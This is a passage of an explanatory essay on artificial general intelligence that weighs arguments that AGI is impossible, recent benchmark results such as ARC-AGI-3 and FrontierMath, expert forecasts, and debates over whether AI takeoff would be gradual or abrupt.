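The low bar for success also shows how far the proof is from describing human behaviour. A random string of letters is almost never a sensible reply to a question, so the chance level in conversation is close to zero. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would easily beat chance, because a person might give that reply in a fair number of conversations. Yet van Rooij and colleagues state that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard, which can't be right if D describes ordinary conversation.

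They could set a higher standard, but they would then have to define "human-like" precisely, which Guerzhoy considers one of the main obstacles to repairing the proof. A reduction has to turn hard problems into cases of learning human behaviour, and nobody can check this without a mathematical description of human behaviour. A computer can efficiently produce nonsense that no person would write, so requiring that the examples can be drawn efficiently is not enough.

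Another possible repair relies on people's ability to follow instructions. With pen and paper a person can carry out any algorithm, so perhaps the record of human behaviour contains every learnable and unlearnable pattern. Guerzhoy doubts that people do this in their heads, since human working memory is small. The pattern may be much easier to learn if the data include the steps people write down, and the task may become unreasonable if they don't. For example, nobody could learn to predict messages that a person encrypts with a secret random key, but AGI doesn't need that ability. For the repair to work, the unlearnable part of human behaviour would have to be something AGI does need.

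Van Rooij and colleagues also say that their result is a lower bound on the real difficulty because it assumes ideal conditions. Perfect data make Ingenia's job easier, but having to learn from any distribution makes it harder, and they have not shown that the first effect outweighs the second.

### Worst cases and typical cases

A small example shows how misleading a result about all distributions can be. Suppose each situation is a row of 200 squares, each black or white at random, and the correct response is "yes" or "no". In one world, the response is "yes" if a certain square is black and "no" if it is white, but the learner doesn't know which square matters. Each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong squares. After 15 examples, the chance that any wrong square remains is less than 1 per cent.

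In another world, a good cipher with a secret 128-bit key computes the response from the row. The rule is a short program that runs almost instantly, as the theorem allows. But there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, and a learner without the key has no known way to do noticeably better than chance in a reasonable time.

A method that worked in every world would have to break the cipher, so if the cipher is secure, no fast method works in every world, however easy the first world is. Computer scientists call this worst-case hardness. It matters for AGI only if learning what people do is more like breaking the cipher than like finding the square.

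A learner that considers only single squares would do extremely well in the first world and fail in the second. Its preference for some patterns over others is called an inductive bias, and every learner has one. No bias is better than another when averaged over all conceivable problems, but a bias can suit a particular problem very well. The network that succeeded on ImageNet was convolutional, so it looked for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This suits photographs, where an object can appear anywhere. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find the right bias for AGI, but nobody has proved that it doesn't exist.

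Satisfiability, too, is NP-hard in general but has easy cases. If no condition mentions more than two switches, a fast method always works. Other cases may have some regularity that a solver can use. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* adds that people can sometimes avoid the hard problem altogether. For instance, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thought requires solving the "frame problem", which is roughly the problem of working out which beliefs an event should change. This problem is intractable in general, but people get by without solving it exactly, and a machine might do the same.

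None of this shows that human behaviour is easy to learn. It might still have a structure that no practical method can learn, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved otherwise. The conversations and software that AI systems now produce are better evidence of what practical methods can learn than a theorem about arbitrary data.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument

In their 2023 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Landgrebe and Smith give a different argument that AGI is impossible. They hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do. But the brain is a complex system, and they say that no mathematical model can predict such systems reliably enough. The computer scientist William Rapaport sets out their reasoning and replies to it in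 *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2023).

They give two main reasons for this: the behaviour of a complex system depends on a long history, not just its last one or two states, and averaging over time and space loses information about the system. They argue that any approximation will drift away from reality exponentially. They apply the same reasoning to language, claiming that "there is no distribution from which one could sample adequate training material".

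Rapaport replies that "cannot" could mean either that people don't currently know how to model complex systems or that no method could ever exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but, he argues, offer evidence only for the first. They repeatedly write of "known" or "existing" mathematics. They say new mathematics would take a discovery greater than calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having ruled it out. That is an appeal to authority, and people before Newton could have ruled out calculus in the same way.

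Landgrebe and Smith compare their claim to Alan Turing's result on the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing assumed that a program could always decide this and derived a contradiction, so no future discovery can overturn his result. Rapaport finds no proof of this kind in their book.

He also rejects the premise that AGI requires an emulation. An emulation copies how a system works inside, while a simulation only has to produce the same results. AGI only has to perform within the range of human ability, without reproducing any particular brain. People also act on incomplete models of a complicated world. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are nowhere near that reliable.

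Another flaw in the argument is that a machine can behave like a system without being able to predict exactly what that system will do. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, yet it can produce a year of realistic weather. Similarly, a machine could hold a sensible conversation without being able to predict what a particular person would have said. Exponential drift is a good reason to doubt long-range predictions of someone's behaviour, but a much weaker reason to doubt that a machine could be intelligent.

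Rapaport's reply doesn't show that better methods exist. The brain may be too complicated for people to reproduce with any mathematics they ever discover. But that would be a practical limit, and the way to find out whether it exists is to keep trying.

### What a proof would have to establish

A proof that AGI is impossible would first need a precise definition of AGI. AGI has to match capable humans at cognitive work, without having to behave like them. Chess programs, for example, beat people without playing as people do. A proof that machines can't imitate human behaviour would therefore not show that AGI is impossible.

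The proof would also have to identify a mathematical property, give evidence that the tasks people perform have it, and show that it makes those tasks hard to learn. It would have to cover learners whose inductive biases suit those tasks. And it would have to allow for everything engineers can give a machine besides examples of what people do. AlphaGo, for example, improved by playing against itself.

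Even a correct proof that learning general intelligence is intractable would not show that machines cannot do it. Intractability describes how fast the work grows as problems get larger without limit, but human brains and human tasks are limited in size. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the website gwern.net, objects that arguments from complexity tend to ignore constant factors and the option of adding more resources. A convincing proof would give a minimum number of steps for tasks of human size and show that no computer people could build could perform that many.

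Finally, it would have to explain how humans came to exist. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Guerzhoy argues that if no physical process can tractably produce beings with human-level language, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. This conclusion is too quick, because the observation selection effect makes our existence weak evidence against such luck. The Ingenia Theorem is also about learning from examples of human behaviour, which is not how evolution produced people. But anyone who claims that building a human-level mind is intractable by every method must either accept that evolution was extraordinarily lucky or show what it could do that engineers cannot.

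## What has the progress of AI systems shown about the difficulty?

AI systems have repeatedly passed tests that people once thought only a general intelligence could pass. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued that winning at chess would require general intelligence. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) points out that the best chess programs instead won by searching through possible moves and replies.

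Since 2025, AI systems have come close to the top score on three tests whose designers tried to rule out shortcuts of this kind. This is strong evidence that present methods can solve unfamiliar problems, but weaker evidence that AGI is near, because the tests consist of self-contained problems with definite answers, unlike most human work.

### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to be easy for people and hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, each task shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might make shapes fall as if under gravity, or remove everything except the largest shape. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public tried each task, and at least two of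 them solved it. So the tasks need no training, although a typical person might not solve them all.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people solved all 135 games, while the best AI system scored 0.37 per cent.

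The third test, FrontierMath Tier 4, is a set of research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI published in July 2025.

| Test | Best score at launch | Later scores | Best score by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Low single figures (March 2025) | 37.6% (December 2025) | About 90% (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | 0.37% (March 2026) | 7.8%, then 30.2% (July 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
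| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | – | 97.6% (September 2026, corrected problem set) |

An ARC-AGI-3 score measures how many actions a player needs on each level compared with a human baseline, rather than the share of games solved. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. The formula squares the ratio of the baseline player's actions to the AI system's, so a system that needs 100 actions where the human needed 10 gets 1 per cent for that level. Using fewer actions than the human earns no bonus.

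Most people would therefore score well below 100 per cent. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, wrote that humans reliably score above 90 per cent, but OpenAI estimated from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is plausible because the formula gives about that score to somebody who finishes every level with 44 per cent more actions than the baseline.

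### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the model had two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the scores come from two different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the benchmark's games and determines what the model can remember between moves.

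With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it grows too long. OpenAI had already shown how much these two features matter in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness then discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

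Memory mattered more to Astra's score than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent using the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness.

The Standard score is the right one for comparing models, since they all play under the same conditions. On that measure, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8. Many news reports mistakenly compared Sol's 7.8 with Astra's 99.9, as TNW admits it did. The 99.9 is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because a human player remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but not a harness built for the test.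 ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to manage with the Standard harness.

With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels. The organisers had expected people to keep using fewer actions even after machines could finish the games. People are still much cheaper, though. The 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, which would be $139 a game even if it had covered all 135. The human testers cost about $12.78 for each game they attempted.

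ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress but does not claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. In late October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores.

### Problems that almost nobody finds easy

A FrontierMath Tier 4 problem typically asks for an exact number or formula that a specialist might need weeks to derive, and a program checks the answer. Tier 4 has no ordinary human score, since few mathematicians could solve problems far outside their own field. In a contest Epoch AI held in 2025, about 40 people with strong mathematical backgrounds worked in teams on 23 easier FrontierMath problems, and the average team solved 19 per cent.

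Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of its problems, which left 43 problems in Tier 4. Astra scored 97.6 per cent on these, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason to treat the score with some caution. A system can also reach a correct final answer without a complete proof. But AI systems have gone beyond problems with known answers. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks that had been open for decades.

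### How long a task can AI systems complete?

The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. It pays skilled people to do a range of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. Task length is the time a person takes, and the AI system may finish much sooner.

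METR measured a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. It later found a problem with its method and cut recent time horizons by up to 20 per cent. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have since put the doubling time at about four months.

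In the spring of 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but it warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that are too hard for it, and few of METR's tasks take people several days. When a system completes nearly every task, METR has to extrapolate beyond its data, and a few more successes or failures can change the estimate by many hours.

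A 50 per cent chance of success is too low for most jobs. In METR's original 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 15 minutes at 80 per cent. That fourfold gap is two doublings, so if both horizons double every four months, AI systems will reach 80 per cent success on tasks of a given length about eight months after they reach 50 per cent. That delay is short, but many employers would want 99 per cent or more, and METR has far too few tasks to measure such a high success rate.

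### Are language models the wrong path?

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, maintains that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He repeated this in a September 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy. In his view, a model that learns to predict text learns how people describe the world, which is not enough to predict the effects of its own actions. Text is also unusually easy to learn from, because a model can give a probability to every possible next word but not to every possible next frame of a video. LeCun wants systems that learn from video and other sensory data by predicting the important features of a scene and ignoring the rest.

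Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against part of this. The model wrote its own compact notation for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. In one maze game with moving guards, where it could also run code, it wrote a program to model the guards' patrols and another to check its predictions against what happened. It had built a model of an unfamiliar world and used it to plan. But the games follow exact rules, and AI systems receive each frame as text, so the test doesn't show that a language model could learn how a wet plate behaves from watching someone wash up.

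Chollet has made a similar objection. Shortly after co-founding ARC Prize in 2024, he called language models a dead end for AGI and said that OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years, according to Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. Language-based systems have since done extremely well on the test he designed to expose their weakness. He could fairly reply that these systems have changed, since companies now also train them by trial and error to reason at length before answering. But that reply greatly weakens his objection, because if a language model with extra training and a better memory counts as a different approach, companies are already pursuing it.

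### Can anyone rely on them?

The psychologist Gary Marcus, who disputed claims in September 2026 that Astra was AGI, has long stressed reliability, arguing that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training data but fail unpredictably elsewhere, so people have to keep checking their work. Even small error rates matter in long jobs. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, and can't correct its mistakes, will finish a hundred-step job without an error only about 37 per cent of the time. If it gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time, that rises to about 90 per cent.

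Recent evidence partly supports him. One test of factual recall penalises invented answers and is scored from -100 to +100. The best score so far is 54, by Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

AI systems also seem to perform unevenly on unfamiliar problems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July, nearly four times the previous record. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games. It stated the hidden rules of one game built from common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way.

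But METR's results suggest that reliability is improving along with ability. The length of the tasks that systems complete 80 per cent of the time has been doubling about as fast as the length of those they complete half the time. Marcus's objection is a good reason not to call present systems AGI, but it doesn't show that progress has stopped.

### What a pass doesn't tell us

Roitblat objects that a system's success on a problem does not show how the system solved it. A general intelligence would pass a test, but so might a system whose method works only on that test. It is therefore a logical fallacy to conclude that any system that passes must be generally intelligent.

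A system can score well on ARC-AGI tests without being generally intelligent. The technology company Cognizant designed a tiny model around the grid puzzles and trained it from scratch in about four hours on a single chip (*Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1*, 2026). It solved about 76 per cent of the public tasks in the first ARC-AGI test, but only about 17 per cent in ARC-AGI-2. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 also built as much human insight as they could into a harness, which scored 95.3 per cent on the public games (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*). In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a game for which it had a handmade harness and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game.

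These examples also suggest answering the objection by changing the problem so that the suspected shortcut no longer works. Astra got its 99.9 per cent with general-purpose settings on games that the organisers had not published, so handmade strategies for those games can't explain the score, but practice on similar games might. The format has been public since March 2026, and The Decoder notes that Anthropic could have trained Opus 5 on puzzles of the same kind. Astra could have been trained on them too. The best check would be a new type of problem that no company had prepared for.

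Roitblat goes further and argues that people do the hard part of the work for AI systems. His example is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares of a chessboard with two opposite corners removed. A computer could try millions of arrangements, but it is much quicker to notice that the missing corners are the same colour and every domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. Roitblat claimed in 2025 that language models could repeat insights like this but could not find one for a problem with no known answer. If OpenAI's account of the cycle double cover conjecture is right, he was wrong about the second part.

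He has a better case on problems that nobody has clearly defined. Mathematicians had already stated the conjecture exactly. Someone deciding what a town should do about flooding must first work out what the problem is, and may never learn whether the answer was right. ARC-AGI-3 tests a little of this, because players have to discover the goal of each game, though there is always a goal to find.

### Learning after training

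Companies train a language model and then release it with its internal settings fixed, so it lacks the continual learning that Hassabis named as a missing piece.

Written notes can give an AI system some of the benefits of experience without any change to its internal settings. Agno, a software company, reports that a small Google model scored about 37 on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, and about 96 after reading notes that GPT-5.6 had written. This is a vendor's own result, and if the notes covered the same games, they partly served as a walkthrough. It is also unclear how much a system can learn this way. Notes work well for rules and facts, but a new employee also learns many things over a year that they could never write down.

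Critics also say that AI systems need far too much data. DeepMind's AlphaStar began learning the video game StarCraft II from 971,000 games between human players, which is more than 18 years of continuous play at ten minutes a game. But Astra needed about half as many actions per level as people did in games it had not seen before. Training a model still takes vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but once trained, the model can learn a new game very quickly. Children also learn the basics far more efficiently than machines do. Whether this inefficiency matters for AGI depends on how much training data exists for the skills that are still missing.

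### Moravec's paradox

Data is especially scarce for physical skills. In 1988 Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around, which became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because animals have evolved them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it.

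The paradox no longer holds for puzzles on a screen. ARC-AGI-3 is easy for ordinary people and FrontierMath Tier 4 is hard for professors, yet Astra scored close to the maximum on both in the same month. AI systems reached that level six months after ARC-AGI-3 launched and fourteen months after FrontierMath Tier 4 did.

Progress in robotics still largely supports Moravec's view. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, but it made frequent mistakes. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, within areas the company has mapped beforehand. A human cleaner or driver can start work in a town they have never visited.

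The main reason may be a lack of data rather than evolution. The internet contains an enormous amount of text but almost no record of what a person's hands feel while folding a shirt. If so, robots may improve quickly once enough of them are in use to collect that data. More data will help less if the skills are hard to learn for some deeper reason. AGI as defined here only has to do cognitive work, so it could arrive before capable robots do, but it would then affect the physical economy more slowly.

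### When do forecasters expect AGI?

In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts, along with superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. People often leave out this condition. Someone who held both median expert views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

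Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has much earlier dates for two questions with different definitions.

| Forecast in 2026 | What counts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AI better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
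| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system that passes a conversation test and a school exam, among other tasks | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system that passes a longer conversation test, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

Much of the gap comes from the definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard is higher than AGI as defined here, and a single occupation that is hard to automate would be enough to delay meeting it. A system could meet either of the Metaculus standards and still be unable to do most office jobs. OpenAI defines AGI as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. EconoTimes notes that Astra's two scores don't establish whether it meets that standard.

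The rest is a real disagreement about whether present trends will continue. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, relies partly on METR's time horizon, and in April 2026 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in the spring of 2026 to a month of human work by the summer of 2027 and a year by late 2028. LeCun would expect the trend to fail before then, because he thinks current systems lack something essential. Even if the trend continued, a system that completed half of all year-long software projects might still be poor at other work.

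Earlier forecasts went wrong in both directions. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. I. J. Good also expected his ultraintelligent machine too soon. Forecasts about particular tests have more often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

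The two errors may have the same cause. People who think a test requires general intelligence will expect machines to take a long time to pass it, and when a machine passes, they will think AGI is closer than it is. Astra's scores should bring forward estimates of AGI's arrival, but by less than the speed of the improvement suggests.

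## Would it take one breakthrough or many small advances?

Nobody knows, but the answer affects how fast the world would change once AGI arrived. If one insight is missing, companies will keep installing chips while researchers look for it, and whoever finds it could immediately apply it on a great deal of hardware. If AGI needs hundreds of separate improvements, each will make AI systems a little better, and people will see AGI coming. Most technologies have improved in fairly small steps, and so has AI so far. A sudden jump is still possible, because the human brain learns in a way nobody has worked out, and a machine that learned the same way might need much less compute than present systems.

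### Hardware waiting for an algorithm

Researchers use the word "overhang" for hardware that already exists and that a new algorithm could put to use at once. If *N* is the number of human-level AI workers that could run on the day of the discovery, then

*N* = total FLOP per second available ÷ FLOP per second needed for one worker

Suppose the world's AI chips can perform 10²² FLOP per second. If each AI worker needs 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the chips can run 1,000 workers at once, so *N* is 1,000. With a more efficient algorithm that needs only 10¹⁵ per worker, *N* is 10 million. For simplicity, assume that training takes no extra time and that every chip switches to the new algorithm immediately. Assume also that each AI worker is as good and as fast as a skilled person, but works all 730 hours in a month instead of about 160.

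| | *N* = 1,000 | *N* = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff who could do the same work | About 4,600 | About 46 million |
| Work done in the first month | 380 person-years | 3.8 million person-years |

A thousand AI workers would be a valuable research staff but would be unlikely to change the world in a month. Their owners would have to build more chips or improve the algorithm to get more of them, which would give other people time to respond. Ten million could work on every open problem in AI research at once, and on problems in most other fields too. They would still have to wait for some results, because adding workers doesn't shorten an experiment that has to run for a week.

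The assumption that every chip switches is generous. A company with 1 per cent of the chips would start with 10 workers in one case and 100,000 in the other.

The overhang also grows with time. If the stock of chips doubled every year, *N* would rise from 1,000 to 10 million in about 13 years without any improvement in the algorithm. An insight that is harder to find could therefore lead to faster change once someone finds it. This is one reason to accept the claim in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon. But this reasoning only works if developers lack an insight. If they lack hardware instead, they will probably build AGI about as soon as they can afford to run it, and *N* will start small.

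### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones?

Hanson, the economist who used the lock analogy for hard steps, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this question in a long series of blog posts in late 2008. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI system improving itself very quickly.

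Yudkowsky thought that AGI would depend on a few deep insights. He thought a small team that found them could build a system that improved itself and left everyone else far behind, perhaps within weeks. One of his main reasons was that human and chimpanzee brains are biologically very similar, yet only humans build cities and rockets. According to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, this suggests to people like Yudkowsky that intelligence may have a "secret sauce", and that anything with it can advance very quickly.

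Hanson imagined UberTool, a company that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the improvements to itself, and then suddenly dominate most industries. He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and by 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. But the tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

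Hanson expected AI to develop the same way. Many groups would build different modules, share tools and copy each other's successes, so growth would be spread across the economy. He said the best competitor's lead tends to be larger when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and smaller when competitors buy from each other, use the same standards or learn each other's secrets.

Yudkowsky accepted these conditions but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse doesn't make an engineer cleverer, but a cleverer AI system could design a better AI system, as Good had argued. Whether that would be enough for an explosion depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

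Yudkowsky and Hanson can both point to language models for support. A single general training method has produced systems that translate, write software and solve mathematical problems, which looks more like the result of a few deep insights, as Yudkowsky expected, than a collection of separately built modules. But these systems also took enormous investment and years of refinement by thousands of people, and several companies have stayed close to one another in capability, which is much closer to what Hanson expected. Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about systems that can do their own research, so the record to date is a weaker test of it.

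### Christiano's case for a continuous takeoff

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that progress would probably be gradual, because before anyone builds an AI system with an enormous effect on the world, somebody will usually build a slightly worse one with a slightly smaller effect. So much money is at stake that companies are unlikely to leave a large and easy improvement unused for years.

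Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's prediction that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by historical standards. He put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

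Christiano gives the chimpanzee example some weight, but thinks it leaves out what evolution was selecting for. Natural selection didn't favour chimpanzees for being good at science or engineering, so large improvements in those abilities may have been easy to make once it started to favour something related. But AI companies try to make each model as useful as they can, so they should already have made the easy improvements. This is a good answer where companies know what to improve, but a weaker one if the improvement depends on an idea that nobody has had.

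Continuous progress can also be very fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The researcher Tom Davidson, whose model the article discusses, measures takeoff from the point where AI can do 20 per cent of the cognitive tasks in the economy to the point where it can do them all. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives about a 25 per cent chance that this takes less than a year and 50 per cent that it takes less than three, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. If he counts only tasks in AI research, the chances fall to 10 and 30 per cent. He expects AI research to be well on the way to automation before AI can do 20 per cent of tasks in the wider economy, so part of the takeoff would happen before the economic measure begins.

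### Could a brain-like method still arrive abruptly?

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, expects a much sharper jump. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence and that a different method will, probably in 5 to 25 years.

Byrnes's evidence that such a method exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with about 100 million repeating units. The instructions for building the whole brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet this one design enabled humans to invent farming, computers and rockets. He concludes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that researchers have not yet discovered.

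Byrnes guesses that a human-level system of this kind could run on something like one gaming graphics card, and that developers could even train it on one. That would create a large overhang, and he expects that the world will already have enough chips for hundreds of millions of such systems, at least ten times the larger figure in the worked example.

Byrnes also expects very little warning. He thinks it might take no more than 30 person-years of research to get from the first impressive result to superintelligence, which 15 people could do in two years. He argues that language models get much of their ability by imitating what people have written, so they become useful early but may struggle to go beyond human knowledge. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Most of the difficult research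 would therefore come before the system could do anything that language models couldn't. After that, developers could make it larger and faster, and run many copies. He expects a sharp takeoff even if the system does no AI research, although such research could shorten it further.

Byrnes challenges believers in a gradual takeoff to name an obstacle that would take hundreds of person-years to overcome once a system is nearly human-level. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* answers that the obstacle would be inefficiency. Early versions might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain, and people would run them on large clusters of chips long before they could run on a graphics card. Somebody would probably use a much bigger cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on one card. Developers might also combine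 the new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

The commenter adds that a simple idea can still take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, but getting them to work as well as they do now took a long time. Go programs also spent years within the range of human ability. The commenter estimates that AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times more compute to go from the level of a skilled player to far above the best players.

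Another commenter points out that natural selection keeps changes that are useful when they appear. The brain must therefore contain many parts that were useful before the whole was complete, so an unfinished copy might be useful too. But engineers may not copy the parts in the order they evolved. A copy of a modern steam engine, built piece by piece, may not work at all until the last piece is in place.

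The objection about efficiency is the strongest. Researchers with a promising idea will usually try it on more hardware if it doesn't work on a little, so the first version to work is unlikely to be the most efficient possible. Byrnes's figure of 30 person-years is also a guess, with no calculation behind it. His view is hard to test in advance, though, because he expects the new method to look unimpressive until shortly before it succeeds. The lack of impressive brain-like systems today is therefore weak evidence either way. Progress by language models is better evidence, since he assumes that they will stall. Astra's results on unfamiliar games make a stall somewhat less likely.

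### How often have technologies jumped?

The research group AI Impacts investigated how often sudden jumps have happened in other technologies. It collected possible examples, found historical measurements for them, and compared each new record with the level the earlier trend would have predicted. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600, a jump to 800 five years later would represent 100 years of progress in 5, which AI Impacts would call a discontinuity of 95 years.

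AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) covers 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate, and 15 had at least one equal to a hundred or more. Many of these trends were too short or irregular to predict the next point with confidence. Only ten events caused a jump of at least a hundred years that was clearly outside the earlier trend.

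| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern* steamship, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
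| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The ceramic YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature for superconduction | 140 |

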